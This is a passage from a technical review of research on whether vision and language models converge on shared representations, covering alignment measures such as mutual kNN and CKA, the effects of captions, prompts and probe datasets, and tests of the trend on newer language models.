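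The method performed poorly. Procrustes rotation and relative representations, which are both simpler, did much better with the same known pairs. Relative representations describe each item by its similarity to the known items. The first three columns of results give the share of pictures for which the top-ranked text was correct. Guessing would be correct for 0.1 per cent of pictures.

| Known pairs | Functional map | Relative representations | Procrustes | Procrustes on other pairs, if it got every known pair right |
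|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 13.4% | 12.1% | 2.3% |
| 500 | 4.3% | 26.6% | 55.5% | 11.0% |

The last column is a calculation that isn't in the paper. Sarkar scored all 1,000 pairs and doesn't mention leaving out the known ones. Known pairs made up 2, 10 and 50 per cent of the total, and the Procrustes scores are only slightly higher than those shares. If Procrustes reproduced all the pairs it was fitted to, its success rate on new pictures was 11 per cent, far lower than 55.5 per cent but still 110 times better than guessing. The method also discarded half of DINOv2's 768 dimensions to match the width of MiniLM, which may have lowered its scores.

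Sarkar concludes more broadly from the functional map that the models have converged on how much structure they capture but not on how they organise it. The two networks had similar spectra, meaning that their variation was spread similarly over coarse and fine patterns, but the patterns themselves didn't match one to one.

The study has no baseline from comparing two models of the same modality, so it can't show that the mismatch is specific to images and text. Two vision models might fail the same test, because patterns with nearly equal frequencies can easily swap places or mix. Sarkar instead compares the results with those for matching similar three-dimensional shapes, which is much easier. The similar spectra are also weak evidence of convergence because, as Sarkar notes, they may partly come from building both networks in the same way.

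The failure is therefore stronger evidence about functional maps than about the models. Two models could share the three directions Koepke and colleagues found and still fail a one-to-one test if each model's main patterns were mixtures of the other's.

### Two readings of 0.16

A low alignment score may still reflect real shared structure. Training did not reward DINOv2 and a language model for agreeing, yet their overlap is about sixteen times the chance level. Mutual kNN is a strict measure on which even two vision models may score only 0.48, and the Wikipedia captions lower the image-text score further. With richer captions, RSA on the same pictures reaches 0.64. The agreement is also strong enough to match ten classes of pictures to their names without any paired examples.

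On this reading, much of the remaining gap may come from how the models weight information they both have, as with the CT scans that Sun and colleagues could match only after stretching the shared directions. If so, models with a low score would still share information that a simple transformation could reveal.

The argument against convergence is that models with one shared representation would agree on individual pictures as well as on classes, but vision and language models fall short of this. Vision models given the same input come close to this level of agreement with each other, as do language models, so the gap between the two kinds of model isn't just a limit of the measure. Better captions narrow the gap, but only up to a point. Vision and language models agree most along three broad directions, which any two systems might share if people had chosen their training data around the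 same familiar categories. Blind matching works best on such categories, and researchers needed paired data to find the shared directions before they could stretch them.

The evidence against a single shared representation is stronger than the evidence against shared structure. Noise in the usual sense can't explain most of the gap, because models that read the same input agree much better. But information missing from the captions could explain a good part of it. In line with these results, Lu and colleagues consider full convergence across modalities neither achievable nor necessarily desirable. They suggest thinking of alignment as partly shared abstractions alongside information specific to each modality.

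## Experiments that change the captions, prompts and context

An alignment score depends on the captions and pictures as well as the models. Researchers can measure this dependence by keeping the models fixed and changing only their input, so that differences in size or training can't explain a higher score. The score might rise because the new input contains more information, because it changes how strongly the representation reflects information the model already had, or because it averages out quirks in one person's wording.

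### Denser captions

In their original paper, Huh and colleagues ran a small test of how caption length affects alignment. They used Densely Captioned Images (DCI), a dataset of pictures with very detailed descriptions. They instructed LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to summarise each description at several lengths, keeping as much salient visual information as each word limit allowed. Average alignment across all the vision and language models rose with caption length.

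This fits their suggestion that the amount of information shared by the picture and text limits the score, since a longer summary can include more information about the picture. The limit would also apply to text that no picture can convey, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Length also affects how much each word contributes to the final vector, because averaging over tokens gives an odd word choice more weight in a five-word summary than in a hundred-word one. Padding the short summaries with irrelevant text would test whether length matters on its own. Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet captions at least suggest that extra length doesn't raise the score indefinitely, since gains stopped at 100 to 250 words.

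### Asking a language model to imagine seeing

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, kept the captions the same and changed the prompt around them. Isola and Cheung also co-wrote the original paper. The researchers compared three prompts on Qwen3 language models, which learned only from text. The SEE cue asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption describes, the HEAR cue asked it to imagine hearing it, and the third prompt mentioned neither sense.

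The model then wrote a continuation, usually of 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its vectors over those tokens and over all layers. They computed mutual kNN between these averages and the vectors from two encoders trained without text, DINOv2-Base for pictures and BEATs for sounds. The data were the 1,024 Wikipedia items and 975 captioned sound clips from AudioCaps.

Letting Qwen3-32B write a continuation raised alignment even without a cue. The SEE cue raised alignment with DINOv2 further and lowered it with BEATs, while the HEAR cue did the reverse. When the representation came from a single pass over the prompt, with no generated text, the cues reduced alignment. Huh and colleagues' prompt, also used without generation, had given slightly lower scores than plain captions.

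One Wikipedia caption describes nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the SEE cue, the model wrote about rice, egg and toppings, and the neighbours included stuffed pancakes and spaghetti. But the cue reduced the model's overlap with the vision model for another caption, "MOLA map of Suess", which describes a map of a crater on Mars. There, the model speculated about Narnia and Dr Seuss.

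Alignment rose as continuations lengthened to 256 tokens, but could fall at 512 as the text drifted off topic. At 32 or 64 tokens, the model often did little more than restate the request. Larger models aligned better under the matching cue. The effect of the cues also appeared in Llama 3 and Phi-4 models.

The researchers measured how far the two cues push the representations apart along the line between the average SEE vector and the average HEAR vector. On the Wikipedia captions, the gap grew from 1.95 times the spread within each group for the 4-billion-parameter model to 2.65 times for the 32-billion one. On AudioCaps, it grew from 3.1 to 4.5 times. These increases are not gains in alignment, because the printed continuations tend to open by restating the instruction, which moves every item in roughly the same direction and barely changes which ones are neighbours.

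When Qwen3-14B answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, the SEE cue also modestly raised its score, from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent.

### Controls on the sensory prompts

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten instruction verbs, such as "describe" and "consider", and found the same overall pattern. "Describe" could give higher alignment than the original "imagine". Changing the instruction to a statement, "they imagined seeing", gave much lower scores. The word "seeing" is therefore not enough on its own, and the models seem to be following a command.

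Adding visual vocabulary isn't enough to raise alignment either. When the researchers added ten random visual attributes to each caption, drawn from a list of about 45,000, alignment fell, and it fell further when the attributes replaced the caption. This rules out the trivial explanation that any text full of colours and textures has a representation more like a vision model's. But unrelated words differ from item to item and would add noise under any explanation, so the result doesn't show which one is right.

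In another control, Wang and colleagues prompted a language model to rewrite the continuations without sensory words while preserving the events. Alignment with both encoders dropped significantly. They conclude that sensory language is necessary, but the rewriting also removed other information. In one printed example, a batter, a catcher and an umpire became "three individuals" waiting "for an action to occur". The drop could come from losing details such as people's roles as much as from losing visual description.

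Redirecting the cue is a better test because a general loss of detail would lower alignment with both models. When the researchers had SEE continuations rewritten as descriptions of sound, alignment with DINOv2 fell and alignment with BEATs rose. Rewriting HEAR continuations as visual descriptions had the opposite effect. These results show that the kind of detail matters.

### More frames and more captions

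In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) gave both the vision models and the language models more input. Their main test used 1,024 ten-second videos from VATEX, each with captions by ten people. The captions average about 15 words. For image models such as DINOv2, they averaged the vectors of several frames. Video models such as VideoMAEv2 process short clips directly. For the text, they joined each video's captions into one string and averaged the token vectors from a language model, usually Gemma 2 9B.

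More frames generally raised mutual kNN, and more captions raised it considerably. Across models, the score with ten captions was close to a straight-line function of the score with one:

$$\text{score}_{10}=1.6\times\text{score}_{1}-0.018$$

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a 60 per cent improvement, but the subtracted term makes the gain smaller at realistic scores. A pair of models that scores 0.20 with one caption would score 0.30 with ten, a gain of 51 per cent.

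They also fitted a formula for how the score depends on the number of frames $n_f$ and captions $n_c$:

$$\text{score}=S_\infty-\left(C_f\,n_f^{-\alpha}+C_c\,n_c^{-\beta}\right)$$

$S_\infty$ is the score that the pair of models would approach with unlimited frames and captions. The two subtracted terms are the penalties for having too few of each.

| Fitted value | DINOv2-giant | VideoMAEv2-huge |
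|---|---|---|
| Limit $S_\infty$ | 0.365 | 0.410 |
| Frame penalty $C_f$, exponent $\alpha$ | 0.046, 1.76 | 0.146, 0.75 |
| Caption penalty $C_c$, exponent $\beta$ | 0.132, 1.40 | 0.128, 1.30 |
| Share of variation explained ($R^2$) | 0.996 | 0.979 |
| Score with 1 frame, 1 caption | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Score with 16 frames, 1 caption | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Score with 1 frame, 10 captions | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Score with 16 frames, 10 captions | 0.36 | 0.39 |

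The formula gives the last four rows. DINOv2 gains mainly from captions, and its frame penalty almost disappears after a few frames. VideoMAEv2 gains about as much from frames as from captions, which makes sense for a model trained on video.

Richer input nearly doubles DINOv2's score without any change to the models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that poor test data explains much of the low alignment in earlier work. The results support this, but the fitted limits of 0.37 and 0.41 are still below the 0.48 to 0.68 that pairs of vision models reached on Wikipedia pictures. That comparison is rough because the datasets differ. The limits are also extrapolations, since nobody tested more than ten captions, and a formula with five adjustable numbers will fit most smooth curves well.

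### Noise or missing features

Zhu and colleagues offer two derivations of their formula. In one, each modality gives a noisy estimate of the same ideal vector. Write the video model's vector as $V=V^*+\eta_V$ and the language model's as $T=T^*+\eta_T$, where the ideal vectors $V^*$ and $T^*$ are equal and the errors $\eta$ are independent with mean zero. The cross term then averages to zero, and

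$$\mathbb{E}\lVert V-T\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert\eta_V\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert\eta_T\rVert^2$$

The formula has two separate penalties because the two errors add up. More frames shrink the first error, and more captions shrink the second. The derivation assumes that the parts of the representations that can align match exactly, so it isn't evidence that they do.

The other derivation involves no noise. It assumes that each additional caption mentions further features of the scene, starting with the most important, and that the score counts the features both sides have captured. If importance falls as a power of rank, so does the total importance of the features still missing. This gives the same formula, so we can't tell from the good fit whether extra captions cancel errors or add details.

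The exponents are weak evidence on whether the gains come from averaging out noise. Averaging $n$ independent errors gives a variance proportional to $1/n$, which would make $\beta$ equal to 1. The fitted values on VATEX are 1.2 to 1.4, so the gains level off faster than simple averaging would predict. However, mutual kNN need not follow squared error, and Zhu and colleagues' version of the noise explanation allows other exponents.

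A direct test would compare sets with the same number of captions. Five captions that mention the same objects in different words would mostly average out differences in wording, while five that mention different objects would add details.

### Better scores without new information

A theorem from information theory helps to isolate the effect of weighting. If someone rewrites a caption $Y$ as a new text $Y'$ without looking at the picture $X$, the new text can't contain more information about the picture:

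$$I(X;Y')\le I(X;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable narrows down the other. The inequality applies to Wang and colleagues' continuations because the language model wrote them from only the caption and a fixed prompt. Given a caption that mentions fried rice, a model can add that the dish contains egg, but that detail comes from general knowledge rather than the photograph. The gains from these continuations must therefore come from making relevant knowledge more prominent in the vector, and a cap on shared information can't explain them.

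Zhu and colleagues found the same on a second video dataset, PVD. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro split each detailed caption into ten short ones and told it not to add details. For every model, using just three of the short captions gave better alignment than using the original. The gains levelled off at about six captions for most models.

A printed example suggests why. The original caption for a cooking video has 70 words, four of which are "burger". It also says that the colours are vibrant and that the video is a great tutorial. The ten short captions total 81 words, and each mentions a burger. The original contains all the same facts, but averaging over the tokens of the short captions gives about twice as much weight to the main subject, which best identifies the video.

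Several simple controls would separate this effect from the others.

| Change to the text | What a higher score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Add irrelevant text of equal length | Length or format matters, whatever the content |
| Repeat the same caption | The model reads the caption better when later tokens can draw on a full copy of it |
| Reword one caption several times | Weighting or the averaging of wording matters |
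| Add captions by other people | New details, or the averaging of personal choices, matter |
| Encode captions separately and average the vectors | If this matches joining them, reading them together adds nothing |

Wang and colleagues included a baseline close to the first row, replacing the instruction with a random sentence from a DCI caption. If the sentence changes from item to item, it adds noise, so using one fixed irrelevant sentence for all items would be fairer. In the PVD test, the ten short captions restate the subject many times, so some of the gain could come from later tokens drawing on earlier mentions. Adding a condition that repeats the original caption would show how much this helps without changing the balance of subjects.

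Changing the order of events in a caption tests whether alignment depends on the caption's full meaning or only on the things it mentions. Zhu and colleagues used 512 videos from VideoComp with captions that describe the right events in the wrong order. Alignment fell only slightly, though it fell more for the video models that had aligned best. In a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, language models placed "a red circle appears after a blue circle" closest to the sentence with the colours swapped, which means the opposite. Most of the measured alignment seems to come from shared subject matter, and a longer or more detailed caption can raise the score by mentioning more of what the video shows.

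### One prompt format as a lower bound

The image-text trend in the original study rests on one format, the bare caption. Let $A(m,p)$ be the alignment of language model $m$ with a fixed vision model under prompt $p$. A score from the original format $p_0$ can't exceed the best that the model could reach:

$$A(m,p_0)\le\max_p A(m,p)$$

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models to judge how similar two stimuli are. They similarly argue that the models' answers give a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, because a better model or prompt might extract more.

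This shortfall may differ between models, which would distort the trend. Suppose a small and a large model could both reach 0.25 with a suitable prompt, but score 0.10 and 0.16 on bare captions. The plot would show alignment rising with size, but the difference would come from how well each model processes a caption without context. If the shortfall instead grew with size, it would hide part of a real trend.

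The available evidence doesn't point to such an artefact. Zhu and colleagues found a linear relationship between models' alignment scores with one caption and with ten, with a correlation of 0.998, so richer text widened the differences between models but left their ranking mostly intact. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the larger Qwen3 models still aligned better when given the matching sensory cue. But neither team tested the original 12 language models with a range of prompts. Those models weren't trained to follow instructions, so a sensory cue might have little effect on them, and comparing them with newer chat models would mix differences in alignment with differences in the ability to follow instructions.

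Choosing the best prompt for each model also changes what the score means. The SEE and HEAR cues give the same caption different neighbours in the same language model, and a prompt chosen to maximise agreement with DINOv2 selects whatever part of the model's knowledge DINOv2 shares. A high score shows that the language model can be prompted to arrange captions much as a vision model arranges images. The convergence claim is about the representation that models learn through training, so its proponents would need to specify which prompt, if any, reveals it.

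## Changing the probe dataset

The original image-text trend comes from a single set of 1,024 Wikipedia items, and the study of 78 vision models used 1,000 pictures of scenes. Other inputs would give different scores and might also change which models appear most alike. A change in which models appear most alike matters more, because the convergence claim is about how similarity varies between models.

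### How a ranking can flip

Suppose three image models represent only the colour and shape of whatever is in a picture. Model A gives both equal weight. In model B, colour produces ten times as much variance as shape, and in model C it is the other way round. Each model uses separate, perpendicular directions for the two attributes, which vary independently across the pictures. Linear CKA between A and B then reduces to

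$$\text{CKA}=\frac{c_Ac_B+s_As_B}{\sqrt{c_A^2+s_A^2}\,\sqrt{c_B^2+s_B^2}}$$

where $c$ and $s$ are the variances that colour and shape produce in each model. These depend on the pictures as well as the model. In a set of flower photographs, colour might vary ten times as much as shape, so $c$ and $s$ would be 10 and 1 for model A, 100 and 1 for B, and 10 and 10 for C. In a set of vehicles, shape might vary ten times as much as colour.

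| Pair | CKA on flowers | CKA on vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| A and C | 0.774 | 0.996 |
| B and C | 0.714 | 0.714 |

Model A is closest to B on flowers and to C on vehicles, although none of the models has changed. The flowers differ so little in shape that they hardly test how A and B handle shape.

### Sixty-four vision models on 23 datasets

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how often this happens with real models. They computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, using up to 10,000 images per dataset. Ten datasets cover many kinds of everyday objects, and six cover a single domain such as cars, flowers or pets. The others include satellite images, medical images and textures.

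For any two datasets $P$ and $Q$, they then took the correlation between the two lists of similarities:

$$\text{consistency}(P,Q)=\operatorname{corr}_{(f,g)}\left(\text{CKA}_P(f,g),\,\text{CKA}_Q(f,g)\right)$$

Here $(f,g)$ runs over all 2,016 pairs of models. A consistency near 1 means that pairs relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other. The consistency for the three invented models is −0.12.

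Over all pairs of datasets, the average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. If the similarities followed a joint normal distribution, two datasets with this correlation would rank two randomly chosen model pairs in the same order about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The paper's conclusion that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer from one dataset to another" is fair for the exact values but too strong for their ranking.

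Rankings were most consistent between datasets of varied everyday objects. Pictures of aircraft, retinas and tissue samples gave rankings that matched few of the others. ImageNet, the usual benchmark, was somewhat inconsistent with other datasets, especially with the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Local similarity depended more than global similarity on which images were sampled. Linear CKA became stable with 10,000 ImageNet images, whereas CKA with a narrow RBF kernel needed 30,000 and still varied slightly more between samples. Mutual kNN with ten neighbours is also a local measure, so its scores on 1,024 items may depend considerably on which items are used.

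Language models show some of the same dependence on the dataset. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compares 23 models on encyclopedia text, two sets of mathematics problems and a set of questions about truthfulness. Similarities measured on encyclopedia text agreed relatively poorly with those measured on school mathematics problems. The study's 276 pairs include each model paired with itself, which always scores 1, so any correlation that includes those 23 pairs will overstate how well the rankings agree.

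### The influence of the training objective

Ciernik and colleagues found that the training objective had more effect than architecture or model size on how consistent the similarities between models were across datasets. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from pictures without labels or captions. They were least consistent between image-text models, such as CLIP, and models trained to classify pictures.

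The image-text models were the most alike on individual datasets. Self-supervised models were less alike but more consistent, meaning that the ranking of model pairs by similarity changed less from one dataset to the next.

The researchers suggest that labels and captions teach a model particular categories, which suit some datasets better than others. A statistical effect could also contribute. Self-supervised objectives differ a lot from one another, as the paper notes, so the similarities between these models may be more spread out, which would raise the correlation. Suppose each dataset adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every similarity. Models whose underlying similarities have a standard deviation of 0.2 would then have a consistency of 0.8, while those with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have only 0.5. In line with this, similarities among some of the image-text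 models also changed little between datasets, even though their consistency was lower. Reporting how much the similarities change, as well as the correlation, would help separate the two explanations.

The effects of objective and training data are hard to separate here. None of the image-text models were trained on ImageNet, and only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets. As a check, the researchers picked six models that combine three objectives with two architectures, and compared each with the wider groups. Self-supervised models again gave the most consistent results, but the six models still differed in their training data.

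The researchers also held the objective fixed and compared two versions of each of four older network designs, one trained on ImageNet and the other on pictures of scenes. Similarities were more consistent among the scene-trained networks than among the ImageNet-trained ones. Training data therefore matters too, at least when some models have learned from a narrow domain.

### Similarity and task performance

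Huh and colleagues reported that vision models that solve more tasks are more alike. Ciernik and colleagues tested a related idea, that similar models perform similarly, on each dataset separately. They trained a linear classifier on every model's representation and correlated the difference in accuracy between the two models in each pair with the pair's CKA. If the idea holds, the correlation should be negative.

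The correlation was strongly negative on every single-domain dataset except street-number photographs. It was weakest on ImageNet, where many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. One proposed explanation is that varied photographs offer many usable clues, including backgrounds, so models can succeed in different ways, while telling apart two dog breeds or flower species leaves fewer options. Some of the models had also trained on ImageNet, which might have taught them features that work only on that dataset.

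Two equally bad models also have a small difference in accuracy, and the convergence claim doesn't imply that they should be alike. A more direct test would plot similarity against the accuracy of the weaker model in each pair. Even so, the pairs of models that are accurate but dissimilar on ImageNet are a problem for the claim that good models must share a representation, at least when similarity is measured with CKA.

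Earlier work found that robust models, which resist small deliberate changes to a picture, have unusually similar representations. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that this holds on ImageNet, but that the trend disappears with ordinary pictures from other datasets. On a fixed dataset, changing the similarity measure made little difference.

### Which items, and how many

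Speech researchers can check similarity scores against a known answer. Every vowel has a position on a plane defined by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, so researchers can measure the true distances between vowels from a recording, without a neural network. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) used RSA to compare this layout with 27 representations of speech in 15 languages.

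Pre-trained speech and audio models matched the vowel layout better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545. Choosing a different set of vowels of the same size changed this gap by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times its size. Increasing the number of vowels from 5 to 28 changed it by only 0.005.

The ranking of models still held up when the researchers varied these choices, but the ranking of languages changed. Pooling 15 languages probably helped, because the error from a misleading set of vowels in one language can offset the error from another. Similarly, averaging over several probe datasets should rank image and language models more reliably than adding more items from one dataset.

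### Agreement on obvious groups

Some datasets make agreement easy. If half the pictures are faces and half are satellite images, any competent model will separate them. Suppose a share $b$ of each model's variance lies along the direction that separates the two groups. The rest is spread evenly over $\gamma$ other directions and has no relation to the other model. With a large number of items,

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{b^2}{b^2+(1-b)^2/\gamma}$$

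With $\gamma=50$, CKA is 0.38 when the groups account for 10 per cent of the variance and 0.90 when they account for 30 per cent. Here, the score of 0.90 means only that both models distinguish faces from satellite images, even though a score that high suggests nearly identical representations. Correcting for this requires shuffling only within each group.

Two networks can have similar representations without having learned anything, because similar inputs tend to stay similar in a network's early layers. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* by adding heavy random noise to the weights of a trained image network. Two networks randomised this way had a first-layer CKA of 0.99 on 20 small pictures, higher than the 0.95 between the intact network and a copy trained further on similar pictures.

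Their correction starts with a table $K^0$ of similarities between the raw inputs, such as the pixels of the pictures. For each network, they subtract the multiple of this table that best fits the network's own similarity table $K$:

$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0$$

They then compute CKA or RSA on what remains. As one would expect, the corrected score was higher for the trained networks (0.72) than for the random ones (0.43). With only 20 items, chance similarity may also have contributed to the original score of 0.99.

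In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, and checked whether each pair scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs did so with corrected CKA. With ordinary CKA, either none or 28 per cent did, depending on how the researchers had randomised the networks. From the fifth block onwards, almost none did with either version. The correction therefore helps mainly in early layers, where representations still resemble the input.

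Ciernik and colleagues cite this work as evidence that similarity depends on the probe dataset, but they use ordinary CKA and RSA. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) shows that when a dataset has a symmetry, as a set of rotated pictures does, two networks that do equivalent work can have very different similarity tables. The correction can't solve this problem in general.

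Subtracting input similarity can also remove too much. Two pictures of the sea may have similar pixels because they show the same thing, and a good model should give them similar representations.

Image-text comparisons avoid the simplest form of the problem, because a picture's pixels have little in common with the letters of its caption. But maps tend to look alike, and their captions tend to mention maps, so obvious features could still make the same items neighbours in both sets. A useful baseline would be the mutual kNN score between the pictures' colour histograms and the captions' word counts. Neither requires learning, so this score would show how much of the original 0.16 could come from obvious features.

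### Several captions or pictures per item

Each of the original 1,024 items pairs one picture with one caption. In most real collections, many captions could describe the same picture and many pictures could fit the same caption. Koepke and colleagues tested how this affects the scores of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, using the CycleReward dataset, which has 12 generated pictures for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real photograph. They kept one picture or caption per item as the query and added the others to the gallery one at a time.

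| Measure | Adding pictures per prompt | Adding captions per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | fell from 0.119 to 0.012 | fell from 0.110 to 0.008 |
| Linear CKA | stayed within 0.63–0.66 | stayed within 0.47–0.50 |
| RSA | stayed within 0.56–0.59 | stayed within 0.37–0.40 |

Mutual kNN would fall in the same way even if the two models agreed perfectly. Suppose both arrange the prompts identically, and the image model places all 12 pictures for a prompt close together. A picture's ten nearest neighbours are then other pictures for the same prompt. The language model has only one vector for that prompt, so that vector's ten nearest neighbours must be ten other prompts. The two lists don't overlap, so mutual kNN drops from 1 to 0.

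Setting $k$ to $n/100$ doesn't fix this. With 1,000 prompts and 12,000 pictures, $k$ is 120. The image model's 120 nearest pictures cover about ten prompts, while the language model's 120 nearest neighbors cover 120. Koepke and colleagues' variable-$k$ score stayed stable because it uses a fixed radius and counts all pictures for one prompt as a single item. They therefore treat the fall as a limitation of mutual kNN, not as evidence that the models disagree.

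The steady CKA and RSA scores support this interpretation, but they can't show whether the models represent fine detail similarly. Pairs of pictures that share a prompt are a tiny fraction of all pairs, so the way a model arranges pictures from the same prompt would barely affect these global measures.

In natural datasets with five captions per image or five images per caption, mutual kNN also fell as the researchers added more captions or images. Before they removed duplicates, about a quarter of the Wikipedia images had more than one caption, and 7 per cent of the captions had more than one image. Anyone who measures mutual kNN on a dataset with several captions per image should therefore use one caption per image, combine the captions into one text, or count them as one item.

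### Common and rare words

Models may also agree more about things that appeared often in their training data. Bangachev and colleagues tested this with single English words, because word frequency is easy to measure. They sorted common words by frequency and computed the alignment between language models and text-embedding models on 500 words at a time, moving down the list in steps of 250.

Alignment was higher for more frequent words. It followed an approximately straight line when plotted against the inverse square root of the frequency $f$:

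$$\text{alignment}\approx a-b\,f^{-1/2}$$

This form comes from basic statistics, where the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. A word that appears once per million words of text would have ten times the error of one that appears once per 10,000.

The trend persisted with only words that every model encodes as a single token, and with only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives. It also appeared with several other measures, but not with SVCCA restricted to ten directions. It was somewhat weaker between two language models or between two embedding models.

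The evidence that frequency matters is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The inverse square root fitted both mutual kNN and CKA well, even though they should fall at different rates. In mutual kNN, small errors change only the neighbours near the edge of a list, so the score should fall roughly in proportion to the size of the error, which scales as $f^{-1/2}$. CKA resembles a correlation, and small independent errors lower a correlation in proportion to their variance, which scales as $1/f$. Many smoothly declining curves would probably fit over this range, so estimating the exponent from the data would be a better test.

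Rare words also tend to be more technical and have fewer meanings than common ones, and the controls don't cover these differences. The word frequencies come from general text rather than each model's training data, and the largest models had only 4 billion parameters. The experiment also used no images. If the same effect holds for images and captions, a dataset of famous landmarks would give higher scores than one of obscure villages, even with equally good captions. Sorting Wikipedia items by how often their subjects appear in text would test this.

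### Unfamiliar pictures

Vision models might agree only on the kinds of pictures they have trained on. An informal replication posted on a forum repeated part of the vision-only analysis with ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. The alignment scores from different measures still correlated with one another across models, but they did not when the replication used randomly generated images.

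This is weak evidence for convergence, because it shows that several measures rank pairs of models in a similar order, not that better models are more alike. ImageNet-O consists of ordinary photographs from the larger ImageNet collection, so it tests new categories but not a new kind of input, and some vision models have trained on that larger collection. The post shows plots without a full statistical analysis and doesn't test language models. Molecules unlike those in a model's training data, which a later section covers, are a harder test.

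### Results that carry over to other datasets

The broad ranking of vision models by similarity carries over reasonably well between datasets, particularly among those of everyday objects, but exact scores and claims that one model is another's closest match do not. The link between similarity and performance is strong on most single-domain datasets but weak on ImageNet, so claims about it need to name the dataset. The finding about word frequency holds across most measures and types of text model, but so far only for text.

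There is less evidence for the image-text trend. It has reappeared with some captioned videos, but nobody seems to have repeated Ciernik and colleagues' analysis across modalities. Researchers could compute the original 204 image-text scores on a dozen captioned datasets, with one caption per picture, and correlate them between datasets. They could also check whether the better language models still score higher on each dataset. This would show whether the trend is a property of the models or depends on Wikipedia's pictures and captions.

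## Extending the trend to newer language models

Huh and colleagues wrote that the next generation of bigger, better models might be even more aligned with each other. The strongest language model in their study was Llama-3-70B, from early 2024. If their forecast is right, the stronger models released since then should align better with vision models.

### The check with 55 language models

Koepke and colleagues ran the original protocol on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items, comparing each of 55 language models with four sizes of DINOv2. Nineteen of the language models came from the original study. The other 36 include Llama 2 and 3.1, Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and 3, Phi-4, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

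Six benchmarks measured language ability. HellaSwag and GSM8K come from the original study. Wikitext, which tests how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles, replaces OpenWebText. The additions are ARC Challenge (science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and LogiQA2 (logical reasoning).

For each benchmark, the team fitted a straight line to the 19 old models that predicts alignment from the benchmark score. They then applied this line to the new models and computed

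$$R^2_{\text{new}}=1-\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a_{\text{new}})^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is a new model's alignment score, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction and $\bar a_{\text{new}}$ is the average score of the new models. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the line does no better than guessing the new models' average every time. The table gives averages over the four DINOv2 sizes.

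| Benchmark | R², 19 old models | R², 36 new models | R², new pretrained-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| Wikitext | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 |
| ARC | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 |

The trend partly continues on HellaSwag and Wikitext but fails on the other four benchmarks. On those four, the trend line's typical error is 1.3 to 1.7 times the standard deviation of the new models' alignment scores.

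The paper's main plots show only the new models that beat Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark, to focus on models that should extend the trend. A model that qualifies through GSM8K therefore also appears in the MMLU plot, even if it is no better than Llama-3-70B on MMLU. The R² values in the table cover all 36 new models, including a Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. Koepke and colleagues reported much lower values in the main text of their April preprint, from −8.6 to −3.7, but the values in its appendix match those in the revision. Leaving out weak models could have lowered the values by narrowing the spread of alignment scores, although the preprint doesn't explain the difference.

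### How R² becomes negative

A negative R² on new data means that the old line predicts badly, but it doesn't show how the new models depart from the line. Suppose the old line predicts an alignment of 0.02 plus 0.2 times a model's accuracy. The table shows three invented outcomes for four new models.

| Accuracy | Predicted | Same slope, lower | Shallower slope | No trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
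| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| **R²** | | −0.8 | −1.8 | −5.8 |
| **Correlation with accuracy** | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Alignment has stopped rising only in the last column. In the column with the same slope, alignment still rises with model performance at exactly the old rate, but every model scores 0.03 below the line. If every model scored 0.03 above the line instead, R² would also be −0.8, but the forecast would have been too low.

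Showing a plateau requires estimating the slope among the new models alone, with an uncertainty interval. Koepke and colleagues do report that the new models stronger than Llama-3-70B don't have higher alignment scores, and that the scores seem to level off or fall.

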